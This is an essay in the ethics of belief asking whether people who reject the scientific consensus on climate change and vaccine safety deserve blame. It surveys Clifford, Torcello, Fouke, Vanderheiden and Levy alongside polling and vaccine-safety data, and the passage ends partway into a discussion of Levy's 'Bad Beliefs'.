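# Is It Blameworthy to Reject Expert Warnings? Climate Denial, Vaccine Refusal and AI Risk

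## The two cases and what it means to blame someone for a belief

Many people with no scientific training reject what climate scientists report about global warming or what medical researchers report about vaccine safety. Philosophers who study the ethics of belief, or how people ought to form and keep their beliefs, have asked whether such people are to blame and what would excuse them. Climate denial here means rejecting, without relevant expertise, the settled findings that the climate is warming, that humans are the main cause and that this is a serious problem. Vaccine refusal means declining a recommended vaccine for oneself or one's child. Vaccine hesitancy means doubt or delay that may end in refusal.

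Nearly all experts agree about climate change and about vaccines. Laypeople cannot check the experts' work, so they have to rely on testimony, meaning what other people tell them. Their mistakes can hurt others. People now also dismiss warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but experts disagree about that risk, which makes it harder to judge whether those people are to blame.

### What scientists agree on

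*Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (National Academies, 2025) is a good recent statement of the expert view on climate. The Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote it after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare. Their committee concluded that human emissions are the main driver of long-term warming, that no known natural driver, such as the sun or volcanoes, can explain the observed changes, and that the evidence of present and future harm is "beyond scientific dispute". The committee also acknowledged uncertainties, so a person can doubt a particular forecast without denying anything settled.

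Researchers have measured scientific agreement on human-caused warming by counting papers and by surveying scientists. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) took a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate-related papers published since 2012 and found four whose abstracts were sceptical of it. A separate search, using keywords that sceptical papers tend to contain, found 28. This method makes the total look stronger because it counts a paper as part of the consensus even if its abstract never discusses the cause of warming. Surveying scientists avoids that problem. In *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues surveyed Earth scientists, including 153 people whose climate expertise they had independently confirmed. Of those 153, 98.7% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, as did all of the experts with 20 or more recent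 climate papers. That is a small group, but the result is close to that of the paper count. A scientific consensus is agreement among nearly all relevant experts that has come through open criticism, and without that criticism these figures would mean little.

The best-known vaccine dispute is over whether the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) causes autism. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, then a doctor in Britain, published a study of 12 children in the *Lancet* and reported that the parents of eight of them said their child had developed autism after the vaccine. According to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*, a review article, the journalist Brian Deer later revealed that the paper concealed that the children were a highly selected group, and that Wakefield had taken money from a lawyer who was suing vaccine makers. Ten of the 13 authors withdrew the claim in 2004,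 and the *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

Later studies are much larger. Statens Serum Institut's *Large Danish Study* reports that researchers used national registers of more than a million children to look for links between the aluminium in childhood vaccines and 50 health conditions, including autism and asthma, and found no increase in risk. MMR contains no aluminium, so that result applies to other childhood vaccines. For MMR, University of Washington researchers reviewed the health records of more than 2.5 million American children from 2015 to 2024, following each child to the age of eight or the last appointment. Children who had their first dose before the age of two were no more likely to have an autism diagnosis, according to Technology Networks' *No Link Between MMR Vaccine and Autism, Study Finds* (2026).

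Nobody assigned those children to be vaccinated or not, and parents who vaccinate on time may differ from parents who don't, so it helps that studies with other designs agree. UC Davis Health's *The Measles, Mumps and Rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism* (2026) cites case-control studies, which compare the vaccination histories of children with and without autism. These also found no association. The settled claim that vaccines are safe means that they do not cause the conditions these researchers looked for, above all autism, though they can still have side effects.

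### How many people reject the findings

The widest survey is the World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries during 2025. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports that 13% of adults call climate change no threat at all to people in their country over the next 20 years, almost the same share as in 2019. Another 11% don't know, down from 18%. The interviewers asked about the danger, not the cause, so some of the 13% may accept the science but expect their own country to cope.

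American polls come closer to the definition of denial. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults. In it, 48% said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, 22% said natural patterns were the main cause, 12% saw no solid evidence of warming and 17% were not sure. About a third therefore reject at least one settled finding. Among Democrats, 75% accept that humans are the main cause, compared with 21% of Republicans.

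Other pollsters get higher figures for acceptance. In a February poll, YouGov's *Nearly half of Americans think they will see catastrophic impacts* (2026), 59% said that human activity is changing the climate. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found the same percentage in April. Polls taken within about two months of each other probably differ by 11 points because of their wording and the answers they offered. *Climate Change in the American Mind* also found that 25% of Americans think scientists disagree a lot about whether warming is happening. A person who makes that mistake is in a different position from one who knows what the experts think and rejects it anyway.

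The 17% in Pew's survey who are unsure are not deniers. *Good To Be Skeptical?* (Howdle 2023) illustrates the difference with ghosts. A ghost sceptic thinks there is too little evidence and suspends judgement, while a ghost denier believes that ghosts don't exist. Most people who reject the climate consensus call themselves sceptics, Howdle notes, but the label doesn't settle whether they are sceptics or deniers, or whether the evidence permits either position.

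Vaccine refusal is harder to count, since health agencies mostly count doses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) reports that 92.4% of kindergartners had their MMR doses in the 2025–26 school year. A community generally needs about 95% coverage to keep measles from spreading. Legal exemptions from one or more school vaccines rose to 4.2%, or about 155,000 children, from 3.6% a year earlier. According to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026), MMR coverage was 95.2% in 2019–20, and the whole rise in exemptions since then has been in religious and personal ones, not medical ones.

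But parents of unvaccinated children have not always refused the vaccine. About 280,000 American kindergartners had no record of a full MMR course, so even if every exempt child were among them, some 125,000 would have no exemption. Their parents may have missed an appointment or lost the paperwork. Worldwide, UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) puts the number of infants who received no vaccine in 2025 at 13.5 million, and more than half of such children live in fragile or war-torn places where the problem is often access.

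### Believing, asserting and acting

Pollsters measure what people believe, and schools record whether parents vaccinated their children, but neither tracks what people tell each other. A person can be at fault for a belief, an action or a statement without being at fault for the other two.

A person can hold a belief without expressing it. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 69% of Americans said they rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends. That figure includes people who accept climate change, but it suggests that many deniers don't voice their denial even to people close to them. Someone who does assert it, whether to one relative or a million followers, gives other people a reason to believe it and is responsible for that as well.

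People do not always act on their beliefs. Meylan and Schmidt, in *Refusing the COVID-19 vaccine*, mention people who believe they should have the vaccine but refuse it because they are afraid of needles. A parent might think MMR dangerous and have the child vaccinated anyway because the school requires it. A voter might accept climate science and still back a candidate who denies it, because of the candidate's tax policy. An argument that it is wrong to refuse a vaccine therefore does not show that it is wrong to doubt one, and an argument against spreading climate denial does not apply to someone who keeps it to himself. The actions also differ in how much harm they do. One vote almost never changes an election, whereas an unvaccinated child can infect a classmate within days. The United States had counted 2,371 measles cases in 2026 when Technology Networks published its report, 93% of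 them in unvaccinated people.

### Justification, excuse and exemption

A justification is a reason why an act was not wrong. A man who breaks his neighbour's window to get a child out of a burning house has a justification and has nothing to apologise for. A parent who declines a vaccine for a child with a dangerous allergy to one of its ingredients is also justified.

An excuse reduces or removes the blame a person deserves for an act, but the act was still wrong. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, borrows an example from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. You drive home from an evening out feeling sober, and a reliable friend has assured you that the drinks were very weak. In fact you are over the limit, you drive erratically and the police pull you over. Kauppinen thinks it would be unfair to resent you, though you should still pay the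 fine.

An exemption puts a person beyond blame, at least for now. For example, nobody blames a two-year-old for dropping a phone in the bath. (This is different from a school vaccine exemption, which is a legal permission.) Meylan and Schmidt imagine a modern Don Quixote who can't help believing that he lives in the age of knights. With someone like that, they say, it sometimes seems legitimate to give up on persuasion and make certain decisions for him. So anyone who says that vaccine refusers can't think straight exempts them from blame, but also implies that there is no point in arguing with them.

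Criticising how someone thinks is different from blaming them morally. Buckley describes two climate deniers. Stubborn Sam has plenty of evidence and would feel compelled to change his mind if he looked at it carefully, but he doesn't. Diligent Doug lives in a community whose leaders have shut out all outside evidence; he goes to the library often, and everything he can find there points towards denial. Only Sam is dogmatic. Buckley argues that it can be right to stop taking either man's word about the climate, which is a way of holding a person to account as a believer, and that in Doug's case this carries no blame. Moral blame typically involves resentment or indignation, and it fits people who have shown too little regard for others. Someone with careless opinions about who built the pyramids is a poor thinker but wrongs nobody. To show that Sam is morally guilty, a critic has to connect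 his carelessness to other people, as in W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who talks himself into trusting an unsafe ship and lets passengers sail in it.

### Whether anyone can help what they believe

Blaming anyone for a belief raises an older problem. People seem to be responsible only for what they have some control over, and nobody can believe something at will. Meylan and Schmidt give the example of believing oneself immune to every virus. The belief would be very reassuring, but wanting to hold it does not bring it about, whereas wanting to raise a hand is normally enough to raise it. If responsibility requires that kind of control, nobody is responsible for rejecting climate science.

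Blaming people for their actions instead of their beliefs doesn't avoid this problem. A parent controls whether her child gets the vaccine. But if she sincerely believes that it will harm the child, refusing is what a caring parent would do, so any criticism of her refusal becomes a criticism of her belief.

One common answer is that people control their beliefs indirectly, much as they control their fitness by deciding to exercise. They choose what to read and whom to ask, and those choices shape what they believe. Meylan and Schmidt apply this to Khay, an invented lawyer in her early forties who reads the free newspapers, watches the national news and decides in January 2021 that she should not have the Covid vaccine. On this view, she is responsible for that belief because she could have done things that would have led her not to hold it. Theories of culpable ignorance disagree about how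 much she was obliged to do.

The other answer does not require voluntary control. Conor McHugh, whose account Meylan and Schmidt adopt, holds that people are responsible for beliefs that respond to reasons. Suppose you find your office light on in the morning and conclude that you forgot to switch it off. If your office-mate had told you that she worked late, you would have recognised this as a good reason to think otherwise and dropped the belief. To be responsible for a belief, a person must be able both to recognise a sufficient reason and to change the belief because of it. She only needs to do this in some of the situations where she has sufficient reason.

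Khay passes this test because nothing prevents her from changing her mind. She might well be unmoved to hear that billions of people have had the vaccine, the great majority with no bad side effects, since health campaigns have relied on that fact without much success. But some other piece of evidence could persuade her. Meylan and Schmidt conclude that she is responsible for her belief, meaning only that it is hers to answer for. They go on to argue that the belief is rational.

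The two answers give the same result for Khay but different results for Doug. Doug would give up his denial if someone gave him the real evidence, so on McHugh's account he is responsible for it and needs his isolation as an excuse to avoid blame. If responsibility depends on indirect influence, however, he isn't responsible and needs no excuse, because nothing he could have done in that community would have brought him the evidence.

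McHugh's account also has the awkward consequence that a denier whom no evidence could move would be less responsible than one who is merely a bit lazy, because a belief that someone would keep whatever they learned does not respond to reasons. Meylan and Schmidt give prejudice and indoctrination as the typical sources of such beliefs. A defender can accept this consequence and treat the immovable denier as exempt, like Don Quixote. Or the defender can say that the denier made himself immovable through years of choices about whom to listen to, which relies again on indirect influence.

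## The case for blaming people who reject settled science

In the 1870s the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford published "The Ethics of Belief". Most later arguments for blaming people for what they believe draw on this essay. It opens with a shipowner who has agreed to carry emigrants to the New World. He has reason to doubt that his ship will get there, because it is old and poorly built and has been through storms. He could pay for an inspection and repairs. Instead he talks himself out of his doubts, trusts in providence and watches the ship leave without worry. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

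Clifford thinks the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to trust it. The philosopher Lawrence Torcello (2011), in *The Ethics of Inquiry, Scientific Belief, and Public Discourse*, explains why Clifford rejects the objection that the man did wrong only by sending the ship out, whatever he believed. People who sincerely hold a belief will sooner or later act on it, so it makes no sense to condemn the act and call the belief innocent. They also struggle to weigh the other side fairly once the belief is settled. Clifford concludes that believing something without enough evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone".

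Clifford gave two reasons for condemning careless belief even when little is at stake. Each belief prepares the mind for others like it, so a person who is careless about small things becomes careless about large ones. People also influence each other, so a belief that its holder never acts on can spread to someone who will act on it.

Torcello defends the idea that careless beliefs lead to more careless beliefs by appealing to habits of reasoning. Someone who believes an old house has ghosts because nobody can disprove it will probably believe, for the same reason, that strange lights in the sky are alien spacecraft. Baylor University surveys from 2006 and 2008 seem to count against this. Regular churchgoers were less likely to believe in the paranormal, and people with no religion were the most likely to believe in things like Atlantis, haunted houses and UFOs. If religious belief lacks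 evidence, as Torcello thinks, churchgoers should have been more credulous than other people. He replies that a devout Christian may reject ghosts because they don't fit her religion and blame demons instead, so the same bad habit leads to a different belief. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, since almost any set of beliefs would fit it.

The idea that beliefs spread needs less defence. Fouke (2012), in *Blameworthy Environmental Beliefs*, describes Ed, a student who held no office and made no speeches but had persuaded several classmates that the fuss about climate change rested on bad science. Ed wouldn't repeat his arguments in class. The ones he emailed to Fouke came from websites that set out to debunk global warming, and he never read the scientific reports that Fouke sent back.

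Clifford also tells of religious zealots who spread libels about a group of reformers to turn a community against them. Climate denial often involves a similar accusation. Anyone who rejects what nearly all climate scientists report has to explain why the scientists report it, and a common explanation is that they are lying. A person who accuses them of lying without evidence wrongs them as well as the people climate change will harm.

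### Promoting denial in public

Torcello accepts Clifford's reasons but rejects his conclusion that every unsupported belief is wrong. Someone who thinks that Van Gogh was the greatest post-impressionist, or that the best New World Rieslings come from the Finger Lakes, does nothing wrong by believing it without proof, because these are judgements of value. Clifford's rule also seems to fail its own test, since it is unclear how anyone could verify it. Torcello regards an unwarranted factual belief as a moral hazard. It may lead to harm, so people should guard against it and discourage it in others, but merely holding it does not call for blanket condemnation.

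Torcello argues that non-experts deserve strong public condemnation if they keep publicly promoting a view that contradicts a settled scientific consensus on a matter with serious social consequences, especially as part of political advocacy. This does not cover a climatologist who doubts the consensus and does research to test her doubts, although Torcello thinks she should state plainly what the consensus is whenever she joins a public debate. It also does not cover someone who repeats a false claim once and drops it when a friend corrects her. Where experts disagree, Torcello follows Bertrand Russell's advice that non-experts should suspend judgement.

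Torcello expects the complaint that ordinary people can't follow climate science. He replies that they don't have to, because researchers and teachers are willing and able to explain what scientists agree on and why. He argues that relying on them is no more a fallacy than relying on a doctor or a car mechanic, and that it is never reasonable to prefer a non-expert's opinion to an expert's. This only works if people can tell experts from non-experts. Torcello complains that news programmes often pit two non-experts against each other without explaining the consensus, and a viewer who has watched a few of those debates could easily conclude that nobody knows the answer.

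Torcello calls the scepticism that deniers profess "pseudoskepticism", by which he means that non-experts reject claims science has already accepted and present this as healthy doubt. He gives AIDS denial and the anti-vaccination movement as other examples. The pseudosceptic's mistake is to think that doubt is rational in itself, even when there is already good reason to accept the claim. Torcello (2014), in *Moral Agnosticism*, adds that scientists have already done the doubting, because they reach a consensus only after repeated attempts to disprove a hypothesis have ended up confirming it. A person can be a pseudosceptic without realising it. Somebody who sincerely thinks he is acting in the spirit of science has misunderstood science, but it takes a further argument to show that he is to blame for the misunderstanding.

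Torcello gets part of that argument from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy should settle basic political questions by public reason, meaning arguments that every reasonable person could understand and consider. A Christian who wants a law about the end of life should not appeal only to Christian doctrine. Rawls said citizens may appeal to the methods and conclusions of science when these are uncontroversial. Torcello extends the rule to every political debate in which science matters. Under his version, a senator who opposes a carbon tax may argue that it costs too much or falls too heavily on the poor, but not that global warming is a hoax.

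The comparison with religion is somewhat persuasive. People's religious and political outlooks affect how they read evidence, and scientists have procedures such as peer review and replication for correcting that, while laypeople do not. But the rule also has a drawback, because a layperson who spotted a real error would have to find a researcher to take it up before raising it in a political debate. Torcello does not want the state to enforce the rule, which he says would be censorship, and people should be free to say many things that others ought to condemn.

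He is hardest on public figures, because they reach more people and audiences give their opinions more weight. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, rejected the consensus on HIV and AIDS, and his government promoted lemon juice and beetroot instead of antiretroviral drugs. *Moral Agnosticism* attributes about 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 to the delay in providing the drugs. But Mbeki did most of this harm through his control of the health service, and a private citizen who said the same things would have done a tiny fraction of it. The American celebrities Jenny McCarthy and Jim Carrey, who repeatedly told television audiences that vaccines cause autism, are better examples of harmful speech because they had no power beyond their audience. That also makes it much harder to estimate how many children they harmed.

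Torcello's definition also has trouble with public figures who equivocate. While campaigning for the US presidency, Mitt Romney said he thought the world was getting hotter but didn't know whether humans were the main cause, and that he wouldn't spend trillions of dollars on something he didn't know the answer to. Strictly speaking, Romney was suspending judgement and had rejected nothing. But a politician who says "I don't know" about something scientists do know can spread about as much doubt as one who denies it. Torcello's demand that public figures acknowledge the consensus covers this case better than his definition of pseudoskepticism does.

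### Paying for denial

In 2014 Torcello went further in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Our World's *Climate Science Sceptics Target Philosopher with Toxic Hate Mail*, a report from the Guardian, quotes his argument that people who fund climate denial could be guilty of criminal as well as moral negligence. Criminal negligence normally means failing to avoid reasonably foreseeable harms or threats to public safety. Torcello says that people who pay for denial campaigns can foresee that the public will be less able to respond to climate change, and that they want this to happen.

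As Fouke explains, the law usually calls a person reckless if he knows about a risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if he is unaware of a risk he should have noticed. An executive who knows the science is sound and pays to discredit it is at least reckless. A charge of negligence is more useful against a funder who honestly thinks the scientists are wrong, because believing his own campaign would not be a defence. A prosecutor would still have to show what he should have known and connect a particular harm to his money, when many other things affect public opinion and government policy.

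Conservative media and bloggers were furious. Some claimed that Torcello was attacking sceptical scientists, and others that he wanted to jail people, but he hadn't mentioned climate scientists or called for jailing anyone. Christopher Monckton, a British peer who campaigns against climate science and had called for climate scientists to be locked up, wrote to Torcello's university to suggest disciplinary action. Torcello estimated that he and the university received more than 700 messages, some of them antisemitic or homophobic. He concluded that many people who consider themselves scientifically literate confuse scientific consensus with popular opinion and don't realise that consensus, unlike popular opinion, requires someone to vet the evidence.

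Torcello also said that negligence might be the wrong charge and that "hate speech" might describe the campaigns better. This seems to conflict with his earlier promise that public reason would not be enforced by official penalties, because a negligence charge can target the organising and funding of the campaigns, while a hate speech charge targets what people say. He still said that a public figure who disputes the consensus without first admitting that it exists is incredibly irresponsible but not a criminal.

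Buchanan (2025) argues in *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs* that individuals can be blameworthy for ideological beliefs, and that organisations can be blameworthy for creating the conditions in which people are likely to form them. We can consistently blame both the funders of a campaign against settled science and the people who believed it, just as a fraudster is guilty even if his victim was foolish. But the more skilful the campaign, the less foolish people had to be to believe it, so the case against the funders tends to weaken the case for blaming their audience.

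### What a reasonable person has to know

The political theorist Steven Vanderheiden argued in 2007 that people no longer had an excuse for falling for such campaigns. By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published three major reports. To ignore what the vast majority of the world's scientists recommended after that, he wrote, "can only be described as willful ignorance" (quoted in Robichaud 2016, *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?*). He added that such ignorance would not free anyone from responsibility for the resulting harm, even if the forecasts turned out to be exaggerated.

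"Wilful" suggests a person who suspects the truth and avoids it. Some people do this, but many of the Americans who think scientists disagree a lot may not know that there is a consensus, and their ignorance may be careless but isn't wilful.

Robichaud reads Vanderheiden as accusing people of negligence, meaning that they failed to believe what a reasonable person would have believed. He doubts that a consensus is enough to prove this. Scientists agree about many things that most people have never heard of, and nobody thinks those people unreasonable. Even when the stakes are high, as with the health risks of smoking or not exercising, Robichaud says that what a reasonable person would believe is a question about norms, which scientific agreement alone can't answer.

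Lawyers disagree about how to define the reasonable person. Some ask what anyone in the same situation should have known, while others adjust the standard to the individual, including how he tends to weigh evidence. By the adjusted standard, a man who has learned all his life to distrust climate scientists may be responding rationally when he ignores them.

Robichaud's objection works best for people who haven't heard of the consensus. Someone who knows that nearly all the experts agree has strong evidence that they are right, and needs a good reason to think otherwise. The adjusted standard may still excuse him if he has found what seems to him a good reason. But if the standard is adjusted far enough, it would excuse the most closed-minded people because they are closed-minded, which seems too lenient. A consensus therefore settles what a person should believe only if he knows that it exists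 and can recognise the people who share it as experts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that ordinary people can generally do this, but others disagree.

Vanderheiden later asked less of people. In *The Obligation to Know* (Vanderheiden 2016), he starts from the problem of having too much information. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared modern life to hearing a thousand cries for help every day, each with instructions on how to respond. Nobody can answer or even look into them all, so some ignorance is excusable even when the facts are a few clicks away, but refusing to listen to any of them is inexcusable. People owe more effort when their ignorance could do more harm, and if they make a reasonable effort and still get it wrong, they have an excuse.

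Vanderheiden also thinks governments have to know more than their citizens do. Writers on climate ethics often treat 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment, as the year ignorance stopped being an excuse. That makes sense for governments, which had commissioned the report and employed scientists who could explain it. Vanderheiden considers it a mistake to apply the same date to private individuals, most of whom had no reason to read the report. Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990*, goes further and argues that individuals may still have this excuse well into the future, possibly even highly educated people with almost unlimited access to information. He rejects the objection that they could simply have relied on expert testimony.

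If people should put more effort into informing themselves when the stakes are higher, how much they should read about climate change depends on whether we count the harm from their own emissions or from everyone's. One person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate, so if only those count, she hardly needs to read anything. She should read a good deal if we count the enormous harm that everyone's emissions do together. Vanderheiden leans towards counting the collective harm, since he thinks citizens must inform themselves about harmful practices they take part in.

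The difficulty is smaller for vaccines. A single refusal can lead to a sick child, and a parent cannot easily say that she overlooked the question among many others, because a nurse or a school has usually asked her about it directly.

### Failing to find out

Fouke identifies two ways that ignorance can be a person's own fault. His example is Dr Dinwiddy, who is on the subway when a passenger collapses with a disease that is spreading through the city. Dinwiddy would have known how to treat her if he had kept up with his medical journals. An electrician in the same carriage doesn't know how to treat her either, but nobody blames him, because it isn't his job to know.

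If Dinwiddy knew that he ought to read the journals and understood the risk, but played with his model trains instead, his ignorance results from something he knowingly did wrong, so it doesn't excuse him. But suppose he set aside an evening for the journals, played with his children first, lost track of time, forgot about the journals and went to bed tired. He never decided to neglect his reading, but Fouke thinks he is still to blame, because with an epidemic spreading he should have stopped to think about what his own principles required of him.

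Fouke finds this failure to reflect in climate deniers. His invented example, Joe, grew up in a family that ranted about environmental "wackos" and junk science. His parents never changed the radio station, he visits websites that attack climate science, and he dismisses anything else as soon as he hears it. Joe has never thought "I ought to check this, but I won't", because he is sure that the science is propaganda. Fouke argues that, with so much at stake, Joe should have been especially careful to check whether his sources were credible. Another invented character, Pam, comes from a family who think that ordinary people can't change anything, so she pays no attention to politics or the environment. Fouke thinks she should have checked that belief too, and might have learned something from the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes.

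Fouke says citizens have a duty to trust experts appropriately, and that amateurs who challenge scientists on ideological grounds have misunderstood their role. He doesn't ask Joe to become a climatologist or adopt new values. When he asks his students whether most Americans would accept, for example, that it is wrong to impose risks on others without their knowledge or consent, they unanimously say yes. That is only what students think other people believe, but few people would openly reject the principle. Joe probably accepts it and doesn't realise that he is breaking it.

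The case for blaming Joe is in one respect weaker than the case against Dinwiddy. Dinwiddy accepted that he should read the journals, but Joe thinks he has already looked into the climate and found the truth, so he sees nothing left to investigate. Robichaud objects that if Joe doesn't know he ought to reflect, his failure to reflect also results from ignorance.

Fouke's best reply comes from the philosopher James Montmarquet, whom he quotes. Montmarquet thinks it irresponsible to refuse to reconsider a belief when one knows, or should know, that acting on it would be morally catastrophic if it were false. Joe doesn't need to believe in global warming to see that the consequences of being wrong about it would be terrible. This is a good argument, but it can't apply to every warning of disaster, or people would have to investigate every doomsday cult. It applies when the people giving the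 warning are credible, and Joe's family taught him to doubt that they are.

Even if Joe is to blame, it may be a bad idea to tell him so. Fouke wants people to speak plainly to their neighbours about the moral side of environmental beliefs, but warns that an accusing attitude would backfire. Vanderheiden is more hopeful about reproach. He draws on the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, who argues that when a harmful practice is normal, people take silence as approval, so reproach can teach them that something is wrong. This is a reason to express blame even when ignorance is widespread, but it doesn't show that any particular person deserves it.

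### People who keep their denial to themselves

Torcello reserves his strongest criticism for people who make unwarranted claims in public debate, which leaves out the many deniers who rarely mention the climate even to their families. He does say that voters have a duty to be reasonably informed and that neglecting it is a serious problem. Ed falls somewhere between the two groups. His private conversation with classmates is hardly political advocacy, but it is the kind of influence that worried Clifford.

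Fouke argues that what people notice and ignore shows what they care about, and that someone who forms beliefs with no thought for the risks to others shows a bad character, whether or not he shares those beliefs. Arnet (2023) gives a similar argument about Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives. On one philosophical view, attributionism, people are responsible for attitudes that reflect on them as people, so Johnson's dismissal of the human harms of climate change could deserve condemnation because it shows callousness. But a man who doesn't believe that the climate is changing isn't necessarily indifferent to the victims, since he doesn't think there are any. To blame him for callousness, a critic has to show that he holds this belief because he doesn't care about others, and the belief alone isn't enough evidence of that.

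Torcello's account fits vaccine refusal badly. His rule is about public speech, so it doesn't apply to a mother who quietly declines MMR for her son, even though the boy could infect a classmate. Clifford's original argument fits her better. Like his shipowner, she is responsible for other people's safety and could have consulted someone qualified.

The mother differs from the shipowner in other ways, however. He saved money while his passengers took the risk, but she is risking her own son's health and has every reason to want the right answer. He also silenced well-founded doubts, whereas she may never have had any if everyone she trusts has told her that the vaccine is dangerous.

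## The case that climate deniers are unlucky and not at fault

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks most climate deniers resemble the mother who declines MMR because everyone she trusts has told her it is dangerous. They believe what people they trust have told them, and nearly everyone who accepts climate science came to accept it the same way. In *Due deference to denialism* (2017), he argues that deniers reason about as well as other people and have had the bad luck to trust the wrong sources.

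Levy first rejects two other explanations. One is that deniers are ignorant or reason badly. They do tend to underestimate how many scientists accept human-caused warming. But Levy cites the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who found that American conservatives with more knowledge and better reasoning skills are less likely to accept the consensus.

The other explanation is overconfidence. In a puzzle called the Wason selection task, people must say which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% solve it alone, and about 70% do when they can discuss it in a group. People, including psychologists who study reasoning, greatly underestimate how much discussion helps. So a person might easily trust his own judgement over that of climate scientists, whose findings are reliable largely because so many researchers criticise each other's work. Levy thinks this may be why deniers aren't troubled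 by disagreeing with scientists. But nearly everyone is overconfident in this way, so overconfidence can't explain why some people reject climate science and others accept it.

### How people choose whom to believe

Levy himself explains climate denial by deference, which means believing something because someone better placed to know says so. Deniers defer as much as anyone else, but to different people.

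Nobody can defer to everyone, so people filter what they hear. Levy says they look for signs that a speaker is competent and benevolent towards them. These checks protect them from fools and from people who would exploit them. A sensible car buyer, for example, discounts what even a knowledgeable salesman says about the car he is trying to sell. Children prefer competent and kind informants from a very young age, and they become more careful about this at around four.

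Adults also treat shared politics or religion as a sign of goodwill. This makes some sense, because a person who shares my values will probably support the things I care about. Levy cites an experiment in which Israelis and Palestinians rated a peace proposal differently depending on whose negotiators had supposedly written it. In another, Americans' opinions of a welfare policy depended much more on which party supposedly backed it than on its content. These experiments show that people are influenced by who is speaking, but not that they should be. The Americans could have judged the welfare policy for themselves, so some of them may have just been loyal to their party. Laypeople have a better reason to consider who made a climate model, because they can't judge the model themselves.

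The environment was not always a partisan issue in the United States. Once people came to associate climate science with the left, a scientist who stated the consensus began to sound like a political opponent to many conservatives. They might still recognise that she was competent, but they stopped deferring to her because they no longer thought she was on their side. Levy suspected that companies that stood to profit from doubt politicised the subject on purpose, though he admitted that historians had not yet done the detailed work needed to show it.

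If Levy is right, we should expect conservatives to listen to people on their own side. One study he cites found that when conservatives corrected false claims about Barack Obama's health care law, the corrections worked on both conservatives and liberals. That supports his account, although the study wasn't about climate change. Denial looks less like bad luck when it comes from dislike of the message itself, and Levy grants that some people dislike it because dealing with global warming probably means restricting free markets.

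### One question, two chains

Imagine a sister and brother, Ruth and Dale, who wonder whether scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Neither has studied science. Ruth asks a colleague whose politics she shares. The colleague has read a newspaper article by a reporter who interviewed a climate scientist about an assessment that hundreds of researchers had written and criticised. Dale asks a friend from church, who has heard a radio host say that the science is unsettled. The host got this from a think tank report that cited a petition signed by thousands of people with science degrees.

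Levy discusses a petition of this kind on an Oxford University blog. He says that even if all the signatures are genuine, the petition is consistent with the claim that 97% of climate scientists accept the consensus, because few of the signatories have expertise in climate science. Dale doesn't know this, and he has never seen the petition.

Ruth and Dale each asked somebody who seemed well informed and friendly. Ruth's chain of deference ends in experts who have tested each other's claims, while Dale's ends in people who mostly haven't studied the subject. Her belief is much better supported than his, but only because of people further up the chain whom neither of them has met. This is why Levy calls liberals "epistemically luckier". They could lose that advantage if the left ever stopped trusting scientists.

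Dale is much like Joe, the man whose family ranted about junk science. Fouke thought Joe should have checked whether his sources were credible. On Levy's account, Joe would check them as people usually do, by asking whether they seemed competent and well disposed towards him, and would conclude that they did.

Dale may also have heard that climate scientists make their claims to get grants. Levy accepts that money can corrupt science and gives the example of the sugar industry, which in the 1960s paid Harvard scientists to blame heart disease on fat. So Dale's suspicion isn't absurd, but he would need evidence that the same thing has happened in climate science.

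Levy's excuse applies much better to people at the end of the chain that passes along climate denial than to those near its start. Whoever wrote the think tank's report could have found out who signed the petition, and the radio host could at least have asked. So one can accept what Levy says about Dale and still agree with Torcello that those who fund or broadcast denial deserve condemnation.

### Other people's opinions as evidence

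Levy (2022) goes further in *Bad Beliefs*, arguing that bad beliefs mostly come from wholly rational thinking. He calls a belief bad if it conflicts with what the relevant authorities think, even though the evidence, or the fact that the authorities think so, is widely available. Good reasoning can lead to a bad belief, just as reading a tourist-office map correctly can get you lost if pranksters have tampered with it. Levy had begun a book that explained bad beliefs by failures of rationality, but he changed his mind during the Covid lockdowns.

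The argument depends on what Levy calls higher-order evidence, which is evidence about other evidence. If a friend recommends a restaurant, you learn that she had a good experience there, which gives you a reason to go even if you know nothing about the food. Similarly, Dale has learned that his friends and the politicians he trusts all think climate change is a hoax. He knows almost nothing about carbon dioxide, but he has plenty of evidence about what apparently sensible people think, and following it is rational.

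In *Response to Commentators*, Levy adds that an ordinary conservative has good reason to think that her news sources and politicians have heard from real experts. Her confidence would fall if the people around her began to change their minds, so she isn't closed to reason. On McHugh's account, this would make her responsible for her belief, but Levy thinks there is nothing wrong with how she formed it.

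### Whether this excuses too much

In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) agree with Levy that improving people's sources of information would do more good than teaching them to think critically. But they think he makes it far too easy to be rational. As they read Levy, his view implies that someone who believes climate change is a hoax because his favourite podcaster said so is rational.

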